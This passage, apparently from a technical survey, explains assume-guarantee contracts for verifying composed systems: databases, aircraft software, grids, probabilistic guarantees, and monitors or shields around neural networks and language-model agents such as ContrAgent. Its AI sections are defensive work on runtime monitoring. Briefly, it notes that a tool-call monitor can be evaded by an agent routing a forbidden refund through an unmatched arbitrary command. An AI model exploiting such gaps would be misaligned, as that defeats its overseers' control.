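Here Inv is the formula and Next describes the possible steps, so every step of the whole system has to preserve the formula. Dardik and Kang divide the system into components, give each one a contract, and look for a local invariant that only the component's own steps have to preserve. Joining the local invariants with "and" then gives an inductive invariant for the whole system.

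The running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases make a change together or not at all. Each database starts in a working state. It can then tell a coordinator that it is prepared, or abort the change by itself. The coordinator orders all the databases to commit the change once they are all prepared, or orders them to abort. The protocol must ensure that no database commits while another aborts.

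In one pair of contracts that works for this example, the coordinator guarantees, without any assumptions, that it never orders a commit before every database has prepared and never orders both a commit and an abort. The databases assume this and guarantee that no database commits if another aborts. If a database aborted on the coordinator's orders, the coordinator cannot also order a commit. If it aborted by itself, it was still in its working state, so it had not prepared and never will, which also rules out an order to commit. This proof doesn't depend on how the coordinator keeps its records, and the databases' internal states don't matter to the coordinator's proof.

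The same argument works for any number of databases, whereas a model checker that enumerates states must be run separately for each number.

Dardik and Kang applied their framework to the classic two-phase commit protocol and to an industrial protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB. The MongoDB protocol belongs to the Raft family, which keeps copies of a database in agreement. According to Dardik and Kang, no existing automatic technique could find an inductive invariant for it. Their framework found one semi-automatically, with human help. The two case studies are evidence that dividing a hard proof into parts can make it feasible. The framework still relies on existing search tools to find the local invariants.

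### Contracts in aircraft software

Industrial tools generally leave the assumptions to engineers and automate the checking. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), from the former American aircraft electronics maker Rockwell Collins, describes one such tool, AGREE (the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment). Engineers describe a design in AADL, a language for the structure of embedded hardware and software, and give each component a contract of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. At every level of the design, AGREE checks whether the subcomponents' contracts together imply the contract of the component that contains them.

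One contract in the presentation assumes an input below 10 and guarantees an output below 50. Another assumes nothing and guarantees that its output is the sum of its two inputs. If two components of the first kind feed one of the second, the final output is below 100 as long as both inputs are below 10. AGREE can prove such facts before anyone writes the code. Because each check covers only one level down, Rockwell Collins expects the analysis to scale to larger designs. At the lowest level, someone must still show that the software meets its contract.

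The checks use *k-induction*. Ordinary induction shows that one good state always leads to another. With k-induction, the proof may assume k good states in a row, provided that the first k states are good. This sometimes makes an auxiliary assertion unnecessary. In the earlier example of two plants with alarm levels 0, 1 and 2, assuming one good state is not enough, because both plants might be at level 1 and would fail in the next minute. Assuming two good states in a row is enough, because no step leads to level 1, so both plants must be at 0 in the second state, and they stay there.

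Rockwell Collins also used AGREE in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Ammann cites HACMS as a precedent for ARIA's work on cybersecurity. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The team rebuilt parts of the helicopter's software on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel keeps programs in separate compartments and lets them communicate only through channels the designers allowed. Expert attackers were given control of one compartment but could not break out of it to disturb the flight.

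The flight software assumes that no other program can alter its memory, and the kernel guarantees this. Less trusted programs could therefore run on the same computer without being proved safe. The kernel's proof also makes assumptions, such as that the processor works as documented. The original proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. HACMS is good evidence that a proven kernel can keep programs from interfering with each other, but it did not prove that the helicopter flies safely.

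### What makes a boundary cheap

A narrow interface helps because it tends to keep assumptions small, and Cobleigh and colleagues expect this to be normal in well-designed systems. But the number of interface variables is only a rough guide. Both boundaries in the "peterson" example have seven, yet one took 175 times as long as the other. The amount of history an assumption depends on also matters. A limit of 100 MW on a plant's load needs no memory, but a limit of 1,500 MWh a day needs a running total, even though both concern the same cable. Grid and plant owners can therefore keep their proofs simple by agreeing on limits that apply at every moment, where the physics allows it.

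Strong coupling makes it harder to prove parts separately. Corbett and Avrunin (1994), in *Towards scalable compositional analysis*, warned that a system of many highly coupled processes may not divide into components that are both small enough to check and have simple interfaces. Engineers can sometimes weaken the coupling by design. The seL4 kernel does this for programs that share a computer, and a hard limiter does it for a plant that shares a grid.

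Repeated parts help only if the proof treats their number as a variable, as in the two-phase commit example. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke enlarged their systems by adding copies of the same task, and separate checking soon hit the same limits as joint checking. A thousand identical vehicle chargers could share one contract, and a proof that holds for any number of them would still hold when the operator installs another. If the parts were different factories, each would need its own proof that it meets its contract, even if all the contracts were the same.

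## How can domains with different models, or only probable guarantees, be joined?

Connected components in the examples so far had the same kind of model, but real domains often have different kinds. Engineers describe an electricity grid with differential equations, in which the frequency changes within fractions of a second. A warehouse is easier to model as a series of events, such as a truck arriving or a compressor starting, which may be minutes apart. Economists may model a market as a set of traders who react to each other's bids, with prices that change every half hour.

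Contracts can connect domains with different models because they refer only to interface variables. Suppose a cold store has twelve compressors that draw 0.5 MW each, and its controller waits at least 10 seconds between one start and the next. The owner can prove by counting events that the load never exceeds 6 MW and rises by at most 0.5·(1 + t/10) MW in any t seconds. The grid operator can then treat the load as a disturbance with these two limits in its differential equations, without modelling the store's trucks or pallets. A market operator can't predict bids, but it can program the auction to reject any outcome that changes the scheduled load by more than 200 MW from one half hour to the next, so the limit holds whatever the traders do.

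### What must a translation preserve?

Such a limit translates a fact about one model into terms another model can use, and the translation can go wrong. Suppose the market limits a plant to 45 megawatt-hours per half hour. This is an average of 90 MW, so the grid operator might read it as "the load is at most 90 MW". But the plant could stay within the market's limit by drawing 180 MW for fifteen minutes and nothing for the next fifteen. The grid's contract requires a limit that applies at every moment, so a limit on the average isn't enough.

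As with Pacti's approximations, a sound translation may assume more or guarantee less than the original, but never the reverse. Every behaviour possible in the original model must have a counterpart in the translated one, because the neighbour's proof won't cover any that are left out. Extra behaviours may make the proof impossible to complete, but they don't make it wrong.

Time lags need the same care, because circular reasoning may depend on them. In a half-hourly market model, traders react to a grid problem one period later, but real automated traders may react within seconds. A proof that uses the half-hour delay would then rely on something that exists only in the model.

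### Limits that must hold between readings

Suppose the plant's controller reads the load once a second and keeps every reading at or below 90 MW. The grid's contract assumes the load never exceeds 100 MW, which the readings alone do not establish. For example, a load of 90 + 30·sin(2πt) MW, with t in seconds, is exactly 90 MW at every whole second but reaches 120 MW in between.

The proof still needs a limit on how fast the load can change. If the load can rise or fall by at most 4 MW per second, it can climb above 90 MW after one reading but must return to 90 or below by the next. In the worst case, it climbs for half a second and then falls for half a second, peaking at 92 MW. For a maximum rate of r, the peak is 90 + r/2, so the grid's assumption holds for any rate up to 20 MW per second. If the meter can be wrong by 0.5 MW, the peak rises by the same amount. A furnace that switches on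 instantly has no maximum rate, so its owner would have to limit the size of the jump instead.

*Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2018) develops contracts of this kind for hybrid systems. Each component's proof uses a full model of that component, including its continuous motion, but represents its neighbours only by values that arrive at separate moments. A contract can restrict these values by keeping a robot's position within a fixed area, limiting how far the robot moves between two messages regardless of the time between them, or limiting that distance to speed multiplied by elapsed time. The contracts can also allow for sensor errors of a known maximum size.

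Müller and colleagues proved that compatible components remain safe when connected. They automated this step in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which generates a proof for the whole system from the proofs for its components. Their components share no variables and exchange values only at separate moments. A grid and a plant affect each other continuously, so each model would need its own copy of the frequency, with a contract that limits how far the copies can differ between exchanges.

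### An algebra for connecting certified components

In their April 2026 paper, Capucci and Myers describe components of many kinds of model as machines with states, inputs and outputs. One function gives the output for each state, and another gives the change of state for each input. The change can be a definite next state, a set of possible next states, a probability distribution over next states, or a rate of change, so the description covers event models, random processes and differential equations.

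Capucci and Myers treat the wiring between components as a mathematical object that needs its own certificate. This requires two checks:

- the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption;
- the components' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole system.

If the wiring and all the components have certificates, the connected system has one too. For example, a grid that tolerates 100 MW can supply a plant guaranteed to draw at most 90 MW and a cold store guaranteed to draw at most 6 MW, since together they draw at most 96 MW. A second identical cold store would raise that maximum to 102 MW, so the wiring check would fail.

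Another rule carries a certificate from a coarse model to a detailed one. Suppose a detailed warehouse model records the position of every pallet, while a coarse model only counts them. If the coarse model never exceeds 1,000 pallets, neither does the detailed one. This holds if taking any step in the detailed model and then counting gives the same number as counting first and then taking the matching step in the coarse model. If returned goods enter through a door that the coarse model omits, this condition fails and the certificate does not carry over. Fitting past data well is not enough to meet the condition. The rule also can't prove a weight limit from a count when pallets differ in weight.

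Capucci and Myers extend the approach to *stability*, meaning that a system which starts near its normal state stays near it and eventually returns. The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the normal state, positive elsewhere, and shrinks over time unless outside influences keep it up. To see how two such certificates combine, let x and y be the deviations of two domains:

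x′ = −x + c·y

y′ = −y + c·x

Take V₁ = x²/2 and V₂ = y²/2. If a stands for the influence c·y on the first domain, then V₁′ = −x² + x·a, which is never more than a²/2 − V₁. The first owner can prove this inequality knowing nothing about the second domain except that it supplies some input a. Once the domains are connected, a²/2 equals c²·V₂. The second owner can do the same calculation, and adding the two inequalities gives

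(V₁ + V₂)′ ≤ −(1 − c²)·(V₁ + V₂)

The sum therefore shrinks whenever c is between 0 and 1. Capucci and Myers call the amount that the wiring feeds back, here c² times the sum, the *slack*. The slacks from successive stages of building a system add up, and their total must stay smaller than the amount by which the components' own dynamics reduce the sum. This requirement is closely related to the small-gain condition and just as conservative for pairs whose couplings have opposite signs.

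The paper supplies an algebra of certificates but no program that checks them. Someone must still find a set of safe states or a Lyapunov function for every component. The theory also has a separate version for each kind of change over time, so an event-based warehouse and a grid described by differential equations would first need a translation into a common kind of machine. Capucci and Myers hope to extend the method to requirements on whole histories, such as conditions that must keep recurring.

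### ARIA's search for a common modelling language

ARIA wants a language for writing down and checking such translations. In the programme's revised thesis, Ammann lists differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets (diagrams of how items move through a process) and several other modelling languages that engineers already use. She argues that committing to one would limit the applications too early. The programme instead seeks a "meta-ontology", a common base for expressing all these languages and combining models written in them. It should handle infinite state spaces, discrete and continuous change, and several forms of uncertainty.

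Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common mathematical foundation and led to the query language SQL. The planned output includes precise definitions, operations for connecting models, and a library of results about when connecting models preserves their properties. Capucci and Myers's algebra belongs to the same line of work, and the thesis lists their paper as further reading.

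*Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024), a summary of a two-day meeting in March 2024, gives the reasons for starting afresh. Existing languages for simulating physical systems, such as Modelica, cannot adequately express probabilistic models of real systems, track versions of those models, or hold proofs about neural controllers. The participants also discussed systems whose models contain no time axis, and estimated that defining how to derive time for them would take another three person-years.

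In May 2026 the common language was still a goal. Even if it is achieved, someone will have to measure or prove the facts that a translation needs, such as that the plant's load changes by at most 4 MW per second.

### Contracts with a stated probability

Some guarantees can't be absolute, because they depend on the weather or on hardware that occasionally fails. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) handles this by attaching a probability distribution to some of the inputs that a component does not control. The others have no probabilities and may take any value the assumption allows.

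Suppose a plant keeps its load at or below 90 MW unless the river that cools it gets too warm, which happens one year in a thousand. The river temperature is a random input with a distribution estimated from records. The grid frequency has no assigned probabilities, so the plant has to cope with any value in the assumed band. In Delahaye and Caillaud's terms, the plant satisfies its contract with level 0.999. The distribution is part of the contract, so a customer can give it to a supplier and ask for a component that works correctly in, say, 90% of runs.

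If two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract with level β₁·β₂. The levels can be multiplied because Delahaye and Caillaud allow composition only when the contracts share no random inputs and neither component controls a random input of the other. They then define the joint distribution as if the two groups of inputs were independent.

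That definition can mislead two owners who describe the same event differently. The plant's contract may use the river temperature, while the grid's contract may use the air temperature around its power lines. Because these inputs have different names, the formal conditions allow the composition, even though a single heatwave raises both. To avoid this, the owners would have to agree on a joint distribution for the weather.

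Later work broadened the theory. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability, the share of time a system works, as well as reliability, the chance that it runs without failing. It also shows how to check satisfaction and refinement by turning them into standard verification problems. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (Hampus and Nyberg) allows continuous time and states, and illustrates its proof rules with an emergency-braking system.

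Computing the probabilities remains difficult. According to *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), probabilistic constraints have exact formulas for only a small set of random models. The paper instead uses conservative approximations, which may reject some acceptable designs.

### Adding probabilities is safe

Owners can join probabilistic contracts without knowing how their failures are related. A contract is broken if its guarantee fails although its assumption has held so far. If no contract is broken during the year, the reasoning for absolute contracts applies and the system is safe. The chance of harm is therefore at most the chance that at least one contract is broken.

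The *union bound* states that the chance of at least one contract being broken is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If each of ten contracts is broken with probability at most 0.001 a year, the chance that at least one is broken in a given year is at most 0.01. The bound holds because adding the separate chances counts every year with a broken contract at least once, and years with several broken contracts more than once.

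The bound holds however the contracts' failures depend on each other. The chance that at least one contract is broken in a year can be exactly 0.01 if no two are ever broken in the same year, but is only 0.001 if all ten always break together. If failures are independent, the chance is 0.00996, so proving independence would improve the bound by less than half a percent.

The sum grows with the number of contracts. For a thousand contracts, each with a failure probability of 0.001, the bound is 1 and gives no assurance. To lower the bound to 0.01, each contract would need a failure probability of at most 0.00001.

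Each probability must also hold for every neighbour behaviour that the assumption permits. Suppose a plant breaks its contract once in a thousand years when connected to a grid whose frequency barely varies. The owner can't use that figure for a grid whose frequency varies across the whole permitted band, perhaps in response to the plant itself.

### Multiplying probabilities can be dangerous

Redundant safeguards call for a different calculation, because harm occurs only if several fail together. Suppose a laboratory has two backup power supplies, each with a 0.001 probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

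Now suppose that 5% of each supply's failures have a common cause that disables both, such as a flooded basement or contaminated fuel. Such a shared failure has probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The other 95% of failures are independent and coincide with probability 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. The total probability that both supplies fail is therefore about 0.000051, 51 times the figure for fully independent supplies.

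A third supply of the same kind would hardly help if the common cause disables it too. The table gives the chance, per million occasions, that every supply fails:

| Number of supplies | All failures independent | 5% of failures have a common cause | Dependence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 51 | up to 1,000 |
| Three | 0.001 | 50 | up to 1,000 |

Without knowing how the supplies' failures are related, an owner can't prove that adding more improves reliability, because the supplies might always fail together. Moving one supply out of the basement may therefore be worth more than buying another. The 5% includes only causes that somebody has thought of, so the real share may be higher.

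Multiplication is still correct if the second number is the chance that the second supply fails given that the first has failed. In this example that chance is about 5%, not 0.1%.

The independence assumption can be implicit in a general framework. When Capucci and Myers place two random components side by side, they treat the components' probability distributions as independent. A modeller who knows of a common cause would have to add it as a separate component connected to both. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents, seeking to certify the combined reliability of several agents without assuming independence.

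### When nobody agrees on the probability

Engineers can estimate how often a common type of pump fails from thousands of records. They have no such records for a new design or a change of government policy, and experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of ten. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Choosing a single probability would make the final result look more certain than it is.

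A contract can give a range instead. Suppose the experts agree only that each backup supply fails on 0.05% to 0.2% of occasions, and that 1% to 10% of these failures have a common cause. Repeating the calculation with the best and worst values puts the chance that both supplies fail between about 5 and 203 in a million. The laboratory can therefore prove that this chance is below one in a thousand, but not that it is below one in ten thousand. The middle of the range is not a best estimate, because nobody has claimed that the values near it are more likely.

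Researchers have built such ranges into contracts. *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design* (Xu, Gössler and Girault, 2010) includes a server contract in which one outcome of a request has a probability between 0.9 and 1, and the other a probability between 0 and 0.1. Feng's doctoral thesis at Oxford expressed assumptions as Markov chains whose transition probabilities are ranges, and developed a fully automated method for learning these assumptions. Prototype tools gave helpful results on a set of standard test cases.

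Ranges lose information when two of them depend on the same unknown. Suppose people agree only that the chance q of a windy winter lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One domain breaks its contract with probability 0.002 in a windy winter and never in a calm one, and a second domain does the reverse. Each domain then has a failure probability between 0.0006 and 0.0014, and adding the upper limits gives 0.0028. But that total assumes q is 0.7 for the first domain and 0.3 for the second, when q must be the same for both. The true sum is 0.002·q + 0.002·(1 − q), which is 0.002 for any q.

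Interval contracts for coupled deviations were too cautious for a similar reason. The remedy here is for both contracts to refer to q by name. According to Dalrymple, the most important feature to model in ARIA's programme is the chance of reaching a given state when that chance is known only imprecisely. Participants at ARIA's March 2024 meeting also considered naming unknowns, by adding named variables for those that have no probabilities. They left open how to implement the names and whether this would help in practice.

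## Can a contract cover a neural network or an AI agent?

Past results don't reliably predict how often a neural network that interprets camera images will fail, because a change in light or weather can produce images unlike any in its tests. The network also usually has no written specification, because its makers train it on labelled examples.

A contract can cover a neural network or an AI agent because it refers only to the component's behaviour, not its internals. The difficulty is proving that the component meets the contract. One can try to prove this for the network alone, or surround the network with a simpler component and prove that the two together meet the contract. If a neural network controls the plant's furnaces and a hard limiter caps the load at 90 MW, the plant guarantees a load of at most 90 MW even if nobody understands the network.

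### Leaving the network out of the proof

An experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways shows what the second approach can achieve. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

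Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and the network out of the proof. They model only the controller and the aircraft, and let the estimates take any value at all. From this model they compute the weakest assumption about the estimates directly, without the trial proposals that L* makes:

1. Connect the controller to the aircraft and mark every violation of the safety rules as an error.
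2. Hide everything except the interface variables.
3. Group together all the states that the same interface history could lead to. If any of them is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Remove the errors. The histories that remain can never lead to a violation.

In the coarsest version of the model, the aircraft has three possible positions (left, centre or right) and three possible headings. If it is on the right and pointing further right, the only safe command is to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates produce that command, and the assumption accepts all three, although two are wrong. The network therefore only has to be accurate enough for the controller to choose a safe command.

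Developers can check conditions like this one on individual labelled pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the camera and network always meet them, the whole system is safe. But a network that meets them on every test picture may still violate them on another, and proving that it never will may be infeasible.

A second assumption, for use during operation, mentions only the estimates, because the aircraft may have no other source for its true position. It is stricter than the first, but a runtime monitor can check it. In the coarsest version it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 possible positions, TaxiNet has 303 possible outputs, and the assumption has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

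The monitor is small because its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can safely reach. In this model the aircraft starts from a known position, and each command moves it in one fixed way. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can use them to track where the aircraft really is. This is in effect dead reckoning, or working out a position from past movements. The model leaves out gusts of wind and slippery surfaces, which could make the monitor wrong.

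Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured the network's error rates on 11,108 pictures and built a probabilistic model from them. An automatic check confirmed that the monitored system never broke either safety rule. They then calculated the probability that the monitor would have to intervene at least once. As runs got longer, this probability approached 1 for both versions of the network, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

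The safety proof holds for any network, even an untrained one. The network's quality only affects how long the aircraft can taxi before the monitor intervenes. An aircraft on the ground can then brake, but other systems need a fallback controller.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

A monitor is less useful when it would intervene too often, or when nobody can describe the safe outputs exactly. Developers may then have to accept test results as part of the argument. Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines several kinds of evidence about systems with black-box parts. It extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes and simulating what happens in them. Every contract receives a lower bound on the probability that it holds, together with a level of confidence in that bound. The evidence can be:

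- a proof that the program Lean 4 has checked, which gives a probability of 1;
- simulated tests, which give a statistical bound (a thousand tests without a failure support a bound of about 99% at 99.9% confidence);
- an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, for which the user states the probability and the confidence.

If two contracts have bounds p₁ and p₂, the tool gives their composition the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is the union bound in another form. The tool also multiplies their confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

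The case study is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. It measures the distance with three sensors and takes the median of their readings. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed only if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's only if there is no rain or snow. The camera system uses machine learning and has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within the stated error, so is the median, whatever the camera system reports. The argument therefore needs no contract for the camera system in these conditions, which make up 35% of the simulated cases. Vin and colleagues spent all their testing time on the other 65%.

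| Testing time | Bound without the sensor guarantees | Bound with the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 77.17% | 87.59% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Each of these bounds is on the probability that the car keeps its distance, and holds with 99.8% confidence. With the sensor guarantees, fifteen minutes of testing gave a stronger result than eight hours without them. Further testing of the sensors could not raise the bound above 99%, because Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as required with only 99% probability.

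The speed controller did not need a proof either. A safety filter replaces its output with full braking whenever the measured distance is too short. The Lean proof covers this filter, while the speed controller's contract guarantees nothing.

A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one case in eighteen. The sensors in the study are simple stand-ins that add errors to the true distance, so the numbers are useful for comparing methods but don't measure how a real car would perform. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The bound also applies only to the mix of traffic and weather in the simulation, and a contract between two domains might permit other environments.

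CoVeNN, a method presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies assume-guarantee reasoning inside a single network. For example, in a network whose layers pass numbers forward, the early layers could guarantee a range for their outputs, and the later layers could assume that range. This uses the one-way rule again, here to prove something about the network itself. However, the proof needs a precise description of the permitted inputs, and nobody has one for "all pictures of a taxiway".

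### Learning agents that rely on each other

The aircraft and the car each contain one learning component. When two AI controllers operate in connected domains, each may also need to rely on what the other has learned. Researchers study this problem in *reinforcement learning*, where agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward. A *shield* is a program that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options during and after training.

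Separate shields can be too cautious. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. Without an assumption about the other agent, each shield must forbid 1, so the team can only play (0, 0), even if (1, 0) would give the highest reward. If the second agent must always choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such obligations. A contract here is a list with one obligation for each agent. Together the obligations must imply the team's safety rule, and each agent may rely on all the others. To avoid an invalid circular argument, the method checks the whole list at once:

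1. Take all the states of a finite model of the agents and their surroundings, and delete those in which an agent has already broken its obligation.
2. In each remaining state, look for a non-empty list of permitted actions for every agent, such that every combination of permitted actions leads only to remaining states. Delete the state if no such lists exist.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

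The contract is valid if the starting state is among those that remain. The remaining states form an invariant set, and each agent's shield enforces its own list of permitted actions. If each agent can work out its current list from what it observes, the agents don't have to communicate while they act. During training, another algorithm tries different valid contracts to find the one that yields the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the safety guarantee also holds during training.

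Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks with two or three learning agents:

| Task | Safety rule | Contracts tried | Found valid | Do ordinary separate shields exist for this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | two followers keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Trains on a single track | no train gets stuck | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Foraging | no failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
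| Route building | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Warehouse | empty robots give way to loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure plates | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | no |

In the pressure-plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Without a contract, either holder might walk away, so the runner's shield keeps the runner out of the doorways. The contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

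The comparison covered 15 learning methods, including ordinary learners, learners with penalties for unsafe behaviour, and a shielded team under central control. Where ordinary separate shields exist, learners with contract-based shields earned more reward than learners with the ordinary ones, and came close to the centrally controlled team. Adalat and colleagues plot the rewards from three training runs per setting. In each task, at most two of the contracts available to the learners were stricter than the safety rule itself, so the experiments show little about choosing among many contracts.

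Each agent meets its obligation because its shield blocks every action that would violate it. The other agents can therefore rely on the obligation being met without trusting what the agent has learned, which the proof does not cover. For two domains with AI controllers, the corresponding contract would require each owner to install a shield and keep it working.

The method lets agents act separately, but finding the shields still takes a joint check, so the agents' owners can't each prove safety on their own. The finite model contains every agent, all their possible actions and the state of every obligation, so it grows quickly with the number of agents. Two companies would also have to disclose enough about their systems for someone to build the model.

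### Teams whose members have different abilities

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use contracts to divide up the training itself. Each contract names a subtask to complete, a time limit and a minimum probability of success. It also specifies how the agent tracks the team's progress and which subtask comes next. Any agent that meets the contract can take on the subtask.

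Each subtask must meet its required probability of success from every state in which the previous subtask might end. Multiplying the probabilities along a plan then gives a lower bound on the plan's probability of success. If each of five subtasks succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, the plan succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

The training procedure assigns subtasks to agents and sets the success probability each subtask needs, aiming to minimize how much the agents must still improve. It then trains the agents, measures their success and revises the assignments. In a maze based on chess pieces, a king, a knight and a rook must press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded in 1% of attempts at its first plate and 55% of attempts to reach the throne. The procedure switched to another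 route and later gave two of the subtasks to the knight. The resulting team completed the maze in the single demonstration that Klukas and Neary report.

Klukas and Neary also compared the contract method with three others on small grid tasks, such as pressing buttons in the right order or cooking soup together. In one, every agent learns the whole task, in another the division of labour is fixed, and the third chooses among ten divisions. With contracts, all five training runs on each task ended with an observed success rate of 100%, while the reliability of the other methods varied from task to task. In short timing tests, the other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long. But those methods trained neural networks, whereas the contract method used simple tables of values, so Klukas and Neary caution that the timings do not isolate the effect of the contracts.

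Each success probability was measured over 128 test episodes and has no proof behind it. Even 128 successes out of 128 would support a lower bound of only about 97.7% at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply to an average starting state, whereas the contract concerns the worst one. No shield enforces the contracts, either. Klukas and Neary prove only that if every agent meets its contract, the team meets its target.

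The proof also assumes that only one subtask is under way at a time, and that the other agents can wait without affecting it. This suits robots that can stand still while another works, but not an electricity grid, which can't pause while a plant finishes a batch.

### Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to query a database or make a payment. Nobody has a finite model of everything it might write, but its actions on other systems go through tool calls, which software can inspect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which checks the sequence of these calls against contracts.

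The contracts use temporal logic to combine simple tests into rules such as "no refund before an approval". The tests can check, for example, which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller has a certain permission, and how many calls the agent has made. ContrAgent turns each rule into a small automaton, so checking uses no language model and the same record always produces the same verdict.

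One contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. At any moment the contract has one of three values:

- *idle* if the assumption has failed for good, so that the contract no longer binds the agent;
- *fail* if the agent has broken the guarantee for good and the assumption has not failed in this way;
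- *active* in all other cases.

An operator can therefore see whether to repair the policy service or the agent. During operation, ContrAgent blocks the first event that would permanently break an assumption or a guarantee. It can also evaluate recorded sessions.

Blocking can enforce safety properties but cannot make an agent act. If a contract requires that every complaint eventually get a reply, it stays active until the session ends, and only then becomes *fail* if the agent never replied.

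The two uses can also give different verdicts on who is to blame. Suppose the agent tries to issue an excessive refund at step 3, and the policy service breaks down at step 9. During operation, ContrAgent blocks the refund at step 3. In a check of the recorded session, however, the assumption is false for the session as a whole, so the verdict is *idle* and the agent is excused. Abadi and Lamport removed this weakness from contracts by requiring the guarantee to outlast the assumption. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses give the same verdict for safety properties, but only for sessions in which the assumption holds. An auditor would need to check which failure came first.

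On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found that ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails. It took orders of magnitude less time per call during operation.

ContrAgent enforces rules on the agent's calls but proves nothing about the language model. Its protection depends on how completely the tests describe the forbidden actions. An agent allowed to run arbitrary commands might issue a refund through a command that no pattern matches. Complete rules are easier to write when the agent has only a few narrow tools, just as a physical domain is easier to model when it has only a few metered connections.

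### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that checking an agent at one level can never be enough. Their example is a care robot with instructions to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. They propose three layers of checks:

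- The user layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the rules, before it considers the surroundings.
- The operational layer uses sensors to check whether conditions are ones for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is taking place, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer keeps the robot's movements safe from moment to moment.

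Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption and holds with a stated probability. If each of three layers fails with a probability of at most 1%, then by the union bound all three guarantees hold with a probability of at least 97%.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a system needs at least three independently certified stages because each kind of safety depends on information that arrives at a different time. The instructions are available first, then the state of the surroundings, and finally the actual movements.

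The premise supports the weaker conclusion that checking the plan alone is not enough, because a plan can look harmless and still be dangerous in a particular corridor. But a single checker could keep running and test each condition when the relevant information arrives. ContrAgent works this way on a small scale, since one automaton can use an earlier approval, the current arguments and a tool's result. Bensalem and colleagues answer that such a checker implicitly rebuilds the three stages inside one component. If that counts as three layers, the claim is only about what someone must check and when, and it no longer shows that the layers must be separate or independently certified.

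A proof can also account for information that has not arrived yet by covering every possibility. If a robot's motors are too weak to injure anyone, an engineer can prove this before the robot has observed any corridors. The assumption in a contract serves the same purpose, but it requires extra caution.

The number of layers also depends on the application. A refund agent has no physical movements to control, while a chemistry laboratory might learn something decisive after each of five steps. Bensalem and colleagues allow more layers as refinements but treat three as the minimum. They also cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents reached a safety score of 60%, and acknowledge that such results are consistent with their argument but do not prove it.

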